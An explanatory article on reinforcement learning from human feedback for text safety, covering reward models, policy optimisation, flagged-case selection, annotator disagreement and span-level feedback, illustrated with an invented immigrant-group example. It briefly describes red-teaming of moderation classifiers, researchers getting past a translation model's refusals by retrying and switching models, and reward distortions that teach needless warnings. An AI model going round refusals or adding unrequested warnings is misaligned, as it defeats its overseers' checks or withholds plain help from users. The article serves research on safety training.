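# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for text safety: learning from flagged cases and annotator disagreement

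## How human judgments are used to retrain a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) retrains a language model using people's judgments of what it writes. A language model is a program trained on text to predict and produce more of it. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Retraining shifts those probabilities, making some replies more likely and others less likely.

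A language model trained only on web text is of little use to most people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with Jeb Bush, John McCain, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. A model with further training answered in two sentences. In part of that further training, the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written. RLHF usually comes next, and it suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as safety. Nobody has a formula for an unsafe summary, but most people can say which of two summaries is worse.

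For text safety, retraining is a loop that starts with the language model writing replies. Classifiers, users and testers pick out some texts for human review, and others are selected because their earlier labels conflict. These texts, with their context, are the flagged cases. Annotators, the people who label, rate or compare texts for training, judge the flagged cases under a safety policy, the written rules on what counts as unsafe. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' judgments and express them as a score. They use policy optimisation to change the language model so that its replies earn higher scores. The changed model writes new replies, and the loop repeats.

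### A forum post and ten annotators

Suppose a user pastes in a post from a local forum and asks for a summary. The post blames the Orvani, an immigrant group invented for this example, for a series of thefts. Reply A says that the Orvani are behind the thefts. Reply B says that the poster blames the Orvani and offers no evidence.

Ten annotators carefully compare A and B. Six call A unsafe and prefer B, because A repeats an accusation against a whole group as if it were established. The other four prefer A because they think B editorialises by adding a remark about evidence, when the user only wanted to know what the post says.

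A preference pair consists of two replies to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. Early projects collected these pairs in slightly different ways. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic's crowdworkers saw a prompt with two replies and marked the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the task. Anthropic collected the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, and for harmlessness it asked workers to write prompts likely to draw out harmful replies. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine replies at a time. A ranking of four replies contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six, so annotators produced many comparisons from one reading of the prompt. Lambert notes that some early work had annotators mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale but used only its direction for training.

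The standard calculation also requires a winner for each pair. How a 6–4 vote should affect the reward is a separate problem, so for now we treat B as the winner.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that one item beats another when each has a score *r*:

P(B beats A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

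The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and no particular value means "safe". A score of 1.2 for Reply B is informative only when compared with the score of another reply to the same prompt.

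*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to earlier research on choice, which began with how people tell sensory stimuli apart and went on to how they choose transport in cities. That research derives the formula from simple assumptions about the person choosing. Each option has a true value, the person perceives that value plus some random error, and the person picks whichever option looks better at that moment. The errors must be independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. When developers pool many annotators' votes into one score, they extend these assumptions from one person to a crowd. They then treat everyone as sharing a single underlying scale, and disagreement as error around it. That is a strong assumption about the forum post, where the four dissenters have a reason they could state.

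Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded judgments probable. For each preference pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

If the reward model gives Reply A a score of 0.2 and Reply B a score of 1.2, it predicts that B will win with probability 0.73. If B does win, the loss is 0.31. If A wins instead, the loss is 1.31, because the model gave that outcome a probability of only 0.27. Training adjusts the scores more strongly when the model gave the actual winner a lower probability. The size of the loss gradient with respect to each score is one minus that probability, so it is 0.27 when B wins and 0.73 when A wins. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model learns which features of a text are associated with winning.

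A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of the next token. It can therefore score replies that no annotator has seen. The method depends on this because annotators supply only a few tens of thousands of judgments, while training requires a score for every reply the language model produces.

### From a score to a changed model

With a reward model in hand, one could simply push the language model towards whatever scores highest. In practice this goes wrong. The reward model is a rough stand-in for the annotators, and a hard enough search will find texts that it overrates. Developers therefore add a cost for moving away from the starting model. The objective is to maximise

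expected reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the starting model, usually the one already trained to imitate good answers, and p is the model under training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far p's probabilities have moved from p₀'s. It is the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the replies y that p writes, and it is zero when the probabilities haven't changed. The developers choose the number β, which sets how strongly the training penalizes a given divergence. The whole second term is called the KL penalty.

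This problem has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues take over from the same literature on choice:

p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In words, multiply each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β), then divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities again add up to one.

In the forum example, suppose A and B are the only possible replies, and the starting model writes A 75% of the time and B 25%. The scores are still 0.2 for A and 1.2 for B. With β = 1, the share of B rises from 25% to 48%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 71%, with β = 0.25 to 95%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. The annotators' judgments are the same in all four cases. Only β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, changes, and it determines whether the model repeats the accusation about half the time or almost never.

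When β = 0.5, the formula's compromise scores higher than either extreme once the penalty is subtracted from the expected reward. An unchanged model has an expected reward of 0.45 and no penalty. A model that always writes B has an expected reward of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.69, so its score is 0.51. The formula's solution, writing B 71% of the time, has an expected reward of 0.91 and a penalty of 0.23, so its score is 0.68.

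Because the solution multiplies the starting probabilities, it never reduces a reply's probability to exactly zero. At β = 0.5, the model still writes Reply A 29% of the time. A good reply that the starting model almost never writes also needs a very large reward before it becomes common.

For a real model nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible reply. Training has to approximate the solution from samples, and the best-known algorithms differ in how they do it. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples a reply, scores it with the reward model, and uses a further model, the value model, to estimate at each token how much reward was to be expected. Tokens that led to more than expected become more likely, up to a limit on how far one round of updates may push them. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without the value model. It samples several replies to the same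 prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each one's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four samples contain three copies of A and one of B, then B stands 1.73 above the average and each A stands 0.58 below it, and training reinforces B accordingly. (One sentence in Zeng and colleagues has GRPO working without a reward model, but their own step-by-step version of the algorithm takes one as an input. The value model is what disappears.)

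DPO (direct preference optimisation) needs neither of these extra models. It comes from solving the formula above for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. Z is the same for two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. That difference then depends only on the language model's own probabilities before and after training. With β = 0.5 and the figures above, 0.5 × ln(0.71/0.25) − 0.5 × ln(0.29/0.75) comes to 1, which was B's original lead in reward. Developers can put this expression straight into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model on preference pairs as if it were its own reward model. In its basic form, DPO samples no new replies during training, so it takes little computation but learns only from replies already collected.

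Whichever algorithm developers use, the retrained model writes somewhat different texts from the ones the annotators judged, so the old judgments apply less well to its output. Developers can correct this by having annotators judge the new model's replies and retraining it on those judgments.

### Where the method came from

Training models on human judgments predates chatbots. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used the method on agents that played Atari video games. People compared clips of play and chose the better one, a model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the predicted reward. *B-Pref* (2021), a later benchmark for this family of methods, describes the predictor as a Bradley-Terry model in which a clip's score is the sum of the rewards at each moment. The mathematics has hardly changed since, but the price of labels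 has. The 2017 paper estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, which is less than a cent per label.

Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to turn its earlier model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs. Training used about 13,000 prompts for imitation, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for policy optimisation with PPO. The prompts came mostly from customers of OpenAI's paid service. Annotators preferred the resulting model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters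 to the original with 175 billion.

The safety results were more modest. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not significantly improve on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not those of humanity as a whole. Even among the annotators, who were few and carefully screened, two people agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

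In the same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described similar work at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with harmlessness as an explicit goal. They updated the reward model and the language model about once a week with fresh human feedback. OpenAI had said that its steps could be repeated, but most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet been through policy optimisation. Bai and colleagues also found that reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, it said it had used InstructGPT's methods with small differences in data collection, and RLHF became common practice.

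### What human labels are still for

Much of the judging no longer involves people. *Constitutional AI* started this in 2022 by having a language model, called an AI annotator, choose the better of two replies according to a written principle. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers can also reward correct answers automatically. No program can check the forum post this way, so developers have to use people, AI annotators, or both.

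In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgment at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the cost of one AI judgment at less than a cent. By his account, human data is still in use, though model-written text has largely replaced human writing as material for imitation. Academic studies find that AI preference judgments do about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human judgments as a competitive advantage. People are also still needed to build tests and settle what the right answers are, and some recent work sends the difficult cases to humans and the rest to a model. Lambert is well placed, but this is one author's view of an industry that publishes little about its data, and he says himself that nobody has properly studied why human data keeps its value.

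His rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgments are consistent but biased. This matters for safety because an AI annotator shown the forum post ten times may well choose B every time. That result looks cleaner than a 6–4 vote, but the objection that B editorialises is missing from the data.

### The parts of the fuller loop

Giving annotators more information could recover some of what a bare vote leaves out. They could be shown the entities in a text, meaning the people, groups, places, organisations or things it names, which in the forum post would include the Orvani. They could also be shown viewpoints, which are statements written by a model of how some person or group could reasonably see the case. One viewpoint might be that of an Orvani shopkeeper in the town, and another that of a reader who wants summaries without commentary. Annotators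 would consider both the entities and the viewpoints when judging the flagged text, and their judgments would contribute to the reward as before.

A limited search found no single published system that combines flagged texts, entities and viewpoints in this way. This is only weak evidence that none exists, especially as companies keep much of their practice private, but for now the full loop is best treated as a design built from separate existing parts. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) provides one such part, using GRPO to train small language models to set out several defensible perspectives on a question. The training data consist of 218,000 social situations with perspectives that a model wrote and people later reviewed. The reward rises with the share of these reference perspectives that a reply covers, falls when the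 reply repeats itself, and includes a small bonus for correct format. The method does not start from texts that people have flagged as harmful, and its reward does not take into account the entities that a text names.

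## Which texts are flagged for review, and which are missed

Annotators read only a small part of what a language model writes, so the method of choosing their cases limits what the reward model can learn. A flagged case is a text picked out for human review as a suspected violation. It becomes a confirmed violation only if a person reads it and judges that it breaks the safety policy, and many flagged cases turn out to be harmless. Researchers can estimate how common harm is from a random sample, in which every text has the same chance of selection, but not from flagged cases, because flagging favours texts that look harmful.

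### A million replies and one classifier

Suppose a language model writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 5,000 are harmful. A classifier estimates the probability that each reply breaks the safety policy and flags every reply that scores above a chosen threshold. It catches 80% of the harmful replies but also flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
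|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 13,950 | 986,050 | 1,000,000 |

Only 29% of the flagged replies are harmful, although the classifier wrongly flags just 1% of harmless replies. Harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so even this low error rate flags more harmless replies than harmful ones. Reviewing the flagged replies is still more efficient than reading at random, which would take about 800,000 replies to find the same 4,000 harmful ones.

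Real rates of harm can be much lower. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's text moderation classifier. Among the user prompts sampled for the paper, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At the rate for hateful threats, the classifier in the example would flag 136 threats in a million texts along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 1.3% of its flags would be correct.

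Nobody reads the 1,000 harmful replies that the classifier missed, and the flagged cases don't reveal them. Developers can estimate their number by auditing a random sample of the unflagged replies. An audit of 10,000 would find about ten harmful ones. Each audited reply represents 98.6 unflagged replies, so developers would estimate roughly 1,000 misses.

The estimate is rough because, by chance alone, the audit could easily find anywhere from four to seventeen harmful replies, which would put the number of misses between about 400 and 1,700. If reviewers also wrongly call one harmless reply in a thousand harmful, they will report twenty finds instead of ten, and the estimate will double. Reading those twenty a second time would correct most of this error with little extra work.

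### Where flags come from

Flagging text by classifier score takes little effort, but the scores depend on surface features of the training text. An early version of OpenAI's classifier labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues found that a similar error on "all immigrants." was likely caused by the training data, in which 17 of the 21 examples containing that phrase were hateful. The forum post about the Orvani would cause the same problem. Reply A repeats the accusation and Reply B reports that the poster made it, but both put the group's name next to the word "thefts", so a classifier that relies on such words will flag both replies or neither.

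*Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports related problems with small classifiers that IBM tried out on a platform with more than 25,000 internal users. Users found that the implicit-hate classifier often flagged innocuous text. Several classifiers were overconfident, usually overestimating the likelihood of harm. They also performed poorly on long replies, because they were trained mostly on short texts, and on the intricate, evasive answers that heavily safety-trained models tend to write.

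User reports can bring in cases that no classifier anticipated, along with a great many false alarms. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, studied a live queue of user reports at Google that covered more than 20 policies. Human reviewers found no violation in roughly 90% of them. In a trial on 2,700 items, a language model of that period could have removed 41.5% of the queue while keeping 95.1% of the violations. Per 1,000 reports, that leaves 585 to read and raises the share of real violations from 10% to about 16%, at the price of discarding five of them. (The trial ran in the background, so it discarded nothing in practice.)

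The content in that queue was posted on a platform, where strangers could object to it, but often only the user who asked for a chatbot's reply sees it. A user who asks for instructions for hurting someone and gets them has no reason to report the reply, and a user who wanted a quick summary of the forum post may not notice that Reply A treats a rumour as fact. Reports therefore over-represent replies that annoy or offend users and miss harm that users wanted or didn't recognise. A later section covers further problems with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which developers can use directly as a reward.

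In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, wrote prompts to draw out harmful replies. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI tested their moderation classifier in-house before each release and found that it gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. It also gave high scores to harmless sentences that contained possible racial terms, such as "I hate black cats!". Such a sentence might take a long time to appear in ordinary traffic. But testers collect too many contrived prompts, and they miss whatever they don't think of or can't read. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that their in-house testing did not scale.

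The last source is disagreement between labels. Developers often have several AI annotators, usually called automatic judges, label the same text as safe or unsafe. When the judges disagree, developers send the text for closer review. This method flags too many borderline texts and too many clear ones that a single weak judge mislabeled. It misses every text that all the judges mislabel.

Such shared mistakes are likely. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), a study of language models that answer from retrieved documents, found that automatic judges systematically failed to separate discussing a danger from recommending it. The study had human annotators apply that distinction, which is close to the difference between Reply B and Reply A. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that automatic judges were better at spotting explicit harm,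 such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. If all the judges overlook bad financial advice, they will agree that it is safe.

*AICompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with companion chatbots, sent 2,295 conversations to human inspection, including 700 that at least five models had flagged. Requiring several models to agree before flagging a text is good for collecting clear cases, but it misses conversations whose harm only one model recognised.

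Developers can also compare a model's label with an existing human one. Thomas and colleagues did this for 80,000 decisions and found 5,896 conflicts, or 7.4%. Researchers then reread 100 conflicts for each of four policies. On hate speech, they sided with the model in 49% of cases and with the original human reviewer in 43%, and the rest lacked the context needed to decide. On violent extremism, they sided with the human in 50% and the model in 34%. The rereaders were not trained policy experts, so the exact shares are uncertain. Even so, a conflict seems to mark a label worth checking, whether the model or the human is right.

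### Active learning

In active learning, the current classifier's scores help determine which texts people label next. The usual rule is to choose the texts with scores closest to 0.5, because their classification is least certain.

A classifier learns more from labels on texts it is uncertain about. For a simple yes-or-no classifier, as for the reward model, the size of the adjustment to a score in training is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A text that scores 0.5 produces an adjustment of 0.5 whatever the annotator decides. A text that scores 0.99 produces an adjustment of 0.01 if the annotator agrees that it is harmful and 0.99 if not. If the score is accurate, the annotator disagrees only once in a hundred times, so the average adjustment is about 0.02, roughly 25 times smaller than for the uncertain text.

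OpenAI's moderation pipeline drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored each text with the latest classifier. It then picked some texts for labelling at random, some from those with high scores, and some from those with scores closest to 0.5. The random picks kept part of the training data representative of real traffic.

Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random selection. For each method, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds of selection. In each round they scored 500,000 production texts, chose about 2,000 to label and added them to the training data. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%. The classifier trained on the actively chosen texts improved more in every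 category.

Active learning cannot find confident mistakes, though. A harmful reply that scores 0.02 is neither high-scoring nor borderline, so only the random picks can include it. Overconfidence like that seen at IBM makes this worse by pushing wrong scores away from 0.5. Achintalwar and colleagues tried conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled texts to decide which labels are plausible for a new text. The classifier abstained when both "hate" and "not hate" were plausible. On the texts it did classify, its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, rose by 3%. Developers could send the texts on which it abstained to annotators as flagged cases.

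Newer work selects cases for review by disagreement between models instead of a score near 0.5. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this to images in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*. They gave an image classifier a written policy and four labelled examples similar to the image being classified. The classifier missed 24.5% of unsafe images when the examples came from 50 images that had caused disagreement, compared with 29.7% when they came from 350 images chosen without regard to disagreement and 41.3% with the policy alone. The result supports active learning only indirectly, because the test images were ones that an earlier model had got wrong and the examples were used in the prompt, not as training data.

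People may also disagree more often about cases chosen this way. Two trained experts disagreed on 24 of 100 images picked through model disagreement and on 17 of 100 ordinary ones. The 95% interval for the difference is −4 to 18 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a 6–4 vote like the one on the forum post will be more common among flagged cases than in ordinary traffic.

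### Who settles a conflict between judges

OpenAI's 2022 system used the then standard method of training a classifier on texts that people had labelled. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards language models prompted with the written policy and overseen by human moderators. A platform can then change what it flags by editing the policy text, without collecting new labels. Small choices of wording and layout can also change the results, and therefore which texts a person reviews.

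*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the amount of human checking depends on how much several language models disagree. The pipeline labels a Chinese safety benchmark, in which each case is a prompt with a model's reply. Three language models first label each case safe, unsafe or disputed. If they disagree, a fourth model, Opus 4.8, reviews the case. Three human experts then inspect a share of the cases at each level of agreement.

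| First three judges | Fourth model reviews | Share inspected by experts | Cases represented by each inspected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | No | 20% | 5 |
| Two against one | Yes | 40% | 2.5 |
| All differ | Yes | 80% | 1.25 |

The experts label each inspected case without seeing one another's answers, then discuss any disagreement with the policy in front of them. Their decision overrides the models. The last column of the table is one divided by the share inspected, and it is valid if the experts' cases are drawn at random within each row. Yang and colleagues say the draw is random for the unanimous cases, where it matters most. Only those checks can reveal a mistake that all three judges share. The other 80% of unanimous cases keep their labels without any human check.

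Other pipelines divide the work differently. For *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) had two language models check possibly harmful Arabic prompts and sent every conflict to a human adjudicator. A second person then reviewed all the prompts, including those on which the models had agreed, to confirm that each could elicit harm. This design is more cautious but takes far more human labour per case. Liu and colleagues used no people at this stage. Their three model judges disagreed on 38 of 392 generated images. After being shown one another's reasons, the judges agreed on 27 of these, and three stronger models voted on the remaining 11. The three first-stage judges were copies of the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence of correctness.

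The simplest option is a majority vote. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used the majority verdict of three fairly small models to decide whether a reply refused or complied, and treated its percentages as only indicative where the judges disagreed on open-ended prompts. A majority vote can miss unsafe replies when one judge rarely flags anything. Abdelnasser and colleagues found that one safety classifier caught only 6.7% of the replies that people had labelled unsafe. When a classifier like that is one of three judges, the majority rarely flags a reply unless both of the others do. For replies from one Arabic model, the other two classifiers flagged 19.8% and 8.8%, while the majority vote flagged 6.9%.

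Some texts never reach a judge. Abdelnasser and colleagues used a language model to translate their prompts into regional varieties of Arabic, and it initially refused 157 of the translations. They recovered all but two by retrying and using a second model. Otherwise, the benchmark would have lost prompts because they were harmful.

### Why flagged cases alone distort the reward

If developers train the reward model only on flagged cases, 29% of its training examples contain harm, compared with 0.5% of all replies. This causes problems with features that annotators like in harmful cases and dislike in harmless ones. If it only lowered every score by the same amount, it would do no damage, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores.

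For example, suppose annotators compare each of the million replies with a second version that opens with a warning about the content. They prefer the version with the warning 95% of the time when the reply is harmful and 40% of the time when it is harmless. Overall, they prefer it in 40% of comparisons, but among the flagged replies alone, they prefer it in 56%.

A very simple reward model that learned a single number, the value of a warning, would set it at −0.39 if trained on all the replies and at +0.23 if trained only on the flagged ones, so the selection turns a penalty into a bonus. Policy optimisation with that bonus would teach the language model to put warnings on recipes, a milder problem related to the over-refusal discussed in a later section. A real reward model also reads the prompt, so it could learn that warnings suit some topics better than others. But the flagged replies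 would include few to ordinary recipe requests, so its scores for those requests would be unreliable.

The 1,000 missed replies distort the reward in the opposite direction. They have features that led the classifier to miss them, such as length, evasive wording or coded language, and the reward model has few examples in which replies with those features lose. Suppose retraining removes every kind of harm that the classifier catches and nothing else. Harmful replies among the flagged cases then fall from 4,000 to zero, but 1,000 harmful replies remain in the model's output, and developers who measured success by flags would wrongly think they had solved the problem.

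### Audits, weights and look-alikes

Random audits address both distortions, because they bring ordinary replies and missed ones back into the data. They can be small relative to the full set. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, had 18 bilingual annotators check 3,000 replies, 5% of those labelled by a model, spread evenly over languages, models and types of harm. The even spread ensures that rare types get checked, but it also makes the sample unrepresentative of the full set.

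Weighting each reviewed case by one divided by its probability of selection corrects the estimate. Of the million replies, reviewers read all the flagged ones, so each has a weight of 1. They read 10,000 of the 986,050 unflagged ones, so each one they read has a weight of 98.6. Adding the audited replies to the flagged ones without weights lowers the warning's share of wins from 56% to 49%, while using the weights lowers it to 40%, the true figure.

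Weighting cannot account for a type of reply that had no chance of selection, which is why the random picks in OpenAI's pipeline mattered. A tester's prompt has no known probability of selection, so its correct weight is unknown. Large weights also magnify errors. In the example, about ten audited replies represent all 1,000 misses, so one wrong label among them counts as almost 99 wrong labels.

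It is also unclear whether weighting improves the trained model. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that almost all work on active learning for neural networks ignores the bias that selection introduces. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) showed how to remove this bias by reweighting, which usually gave better estimates of a model's error. In training, the bias hurt simple models such as linear regression but could help neural networks by limiting overfitting. The example above shows the distortion at its worst because a reward model with a single number is about as simple as a model can be. For a large reward model, the case for weights is strong when developers measure how often harm occurs and weaker when they train the model.

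Developers can also write harmless texts that share the suspicious features of harmful ones. For example, they might pair "The Orvani are behind the thefts" with "The Orvani are behind the new bakery". Training on both makes the group's name useless as a clue, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence.

Markov and colleagues generated 69,000 examples of this sort from templates that put either a demographic group or an object, such as "black blanket", in front of the same insult. They measured the effect on production traffic by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every violation above every harmless text. The area rose from 0.417 to 0.551 for hateful content but fell from 0.165 to 0.093 for extremely graphic violence, which the templates didn't target. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic then raised the area for hateful content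 to 0.843, a larger gain than the look-alikes had brought. IBM's team also reported promising early results from adding harmless news headlines to its training data. Both experiments trained classifiers, so any benefit for a reward model is still an inference.

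## Extracted entities: asking annotators about parts of a text

When an annotator labels a whole text unsafe, the label doesn't show which words were the problem or whom they could hurt. Developers can collect those details by having a program mark up the text and asking annotators to correct the marks. The program usually starts with entity extraction, finding names and sorting them by type, such as group or place.

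An entity is only something the text names, so describing the harm takes three more terms. A span is a stretch of words, here the offensive ones. A target is the person or group harmed. An intent is what the writer wants to achieve. The table marks all four in the forum example. Some of the wording in the post and replies is invented.

| | Forum post | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "Three thefts since the Orvani came to Mill Street. Let's make them leave." | "The Orvani are behind the thefts." | "The poster blames the Orvani for the thefts but offers no evidence." |
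| Entities | the Orvani, Mill Street | the Orvani | the poster, the Orvani |
| Offending span | "Let's make them leave" | "are behind the thefts" | none |
| Target | Orvani residents | the Orvani as a group | none |
| Intent | the poster wants to drive the Orvani out | the user wants a summary | the user wants a summary |

The Orvani are an entity in all three texts but a target in only two. A text can also harm a group without naming it. A call to boycott a bakery because of "who runs it" targets the Orvani but names only the bakery. *SPAR-Hate* (2026), a system in which language models identify the target and the attack in hateful posts, takes the target from the offending passage where possible and uses the surrounding text when the passage has only a pronoun or no subject. It also separates quotation, refutation, irony and reclaimed slang from real attacks, which is why Reply B has no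 target.

### What corrections add to a vote

The ten annotators split 6–4 between the replies. If they marked spans instead, six would mark "are behind the thefts" in Reply A and four would mark "but offers no evidence" in Reply B. These objections are compatible, and "The poster blames the Orvani for the thefts" might satisfy all ten people. A 6–4 vote doesn't identify the phrases that need to change.

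Marking spans can take only slightly longer than comparing replies. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared long replies to questions about reviews, news, encyclopedia pages and research papers. Comparing two replies took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also marked liked and disliked spans and ticked reasons, the task took 455 seconds, 9% more, probably because they had to read both replies closely anyway. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans per reply.

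However, while annotators in this study agreed moderately on which reply was better, their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that leaving a span unmarked doesn't imply approval, because nobody asked the annotators to find every fault. In an earlier study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) also found low agreement on where an error began and ended, but reasonably high agreement on whether a sentence contained a factual error. A sentence is therefore a safer unit for a reward than an exact span.

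### From corrected parts to a reward

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and gave each segment of a reply its own score. The reward at token *t* is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_jk) · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β ln(p(a_t | s_t) / p₀(a_t | s_t))

*k* runs over the kinds of error and *j* over the segments of reply *y* to prompt *x*. R_k is the score from the reward model for error *k*, and w_k is the weight that developers give to that error. T_jk is the position of a segment's last token, and 1(…) equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each score applies only at the end of its segment. The last term is the KL penalty from the first section, applied to each token, where a_t is the token written and s_t is the prompt plus the text so far.

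Their safety experiment measured one kind of error, toxicity, using the Perspective API, a widely used classifier. Each sentence's reward was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text up to and including it. Suppose a summary has three sentences, the second of which is "The Orvani are behind the thefts", and the toxicity score is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.65 after the second and 0.60 after the third. The sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.60 and +0.05. A single reward for the whole summary would be 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, given at the end.

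The three sentence rewards add up to −0.60, which is 1 less than the whole-reply reward. The difference is 1 for any reply if an empty text has zero toxicity, so both methods rank finished replies identically. But sentence rewards show directly that the second sentence caused the toxicity, while training with a single reward at the end takes many samples to establish this.

The experiment used GPT-2 and prompts known to draw out toxic text. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues took the highest toxicity among four outputs, then averaged over prompts. This average was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after training on whole-reply rewards and 0.081 after training on sentence rewards. The sentence-trained model also wrote more fluently than the one trained on whole-reply rewards. But the outputs were at most 48 tokens long, and the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result,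 so some of the gain may be specific to that classifier. Only a second experiment, on long answers to factual questions, used human-marked errors as training data, and the method again did better than ordinary preference training.

Later work gets sentence scores without asking annotators for them. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) defines a sentence's score as the change in reward when the sentence is added, then learns how much weight to give each sentence from ordinary comparisons of whole replies. The resulting model beat a whole-reply reward model by 2.7% on a standard test of reward models. This method can assign blame to individual sentences rather than whole replies, but it can't recover objections that annotators never recorded.

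CH-Wang and colleagues used spans to make preference pairs. They had a language model rewrite one disliked span at a time and treated each version as better than the one before. For Reply A, the pair might be "The Orvani are behind the thefts" and "The poster says the Orvani are behind the thefts", which isolates the fault much better than comparing A with B. Human judges rated the resulting model 169 points above one trained on ordinary comparisons, on the Elo scale used in chess. That lead implies the model would win about 73% of the time against the other, though the 95% interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points.

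Training with DPO on such similar pairs sometimes failed catastrophically. DPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two replies, so training can widen that gap while making both replies less likely. CH-Wang and colleagues used a variant designed for closely matched pairs.

Developers can also reward a model for identifying the right target. *HateXScore* (2026), a set of measures for explanations of hate speech, includes a check that scores an explanation zero if it mentions a group without connecting the group to the hateful content. As a reward, this check would favour "accuses the Orvani of theft" over "mentions the Orvani", but *HateXScore* uses it only for evaluation.

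A score can also be a sum over extracted parts. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to list who might be affected if a chatbot complied with a request, what actions might affect them, and what the effects might be. Each effect is weighted by multiplying its weights for type of action, likelihood, severity and immediacy. Harms add to the score and benefits subtract from it. If an annotator strikes out a far-fetched effect, the score changes by that effect's contribution. The system classifies requests and doesn't train a text generator. Its fitted weights also count a benefit only about 8% as much as a harm, which makes it lean heavily towards caution.

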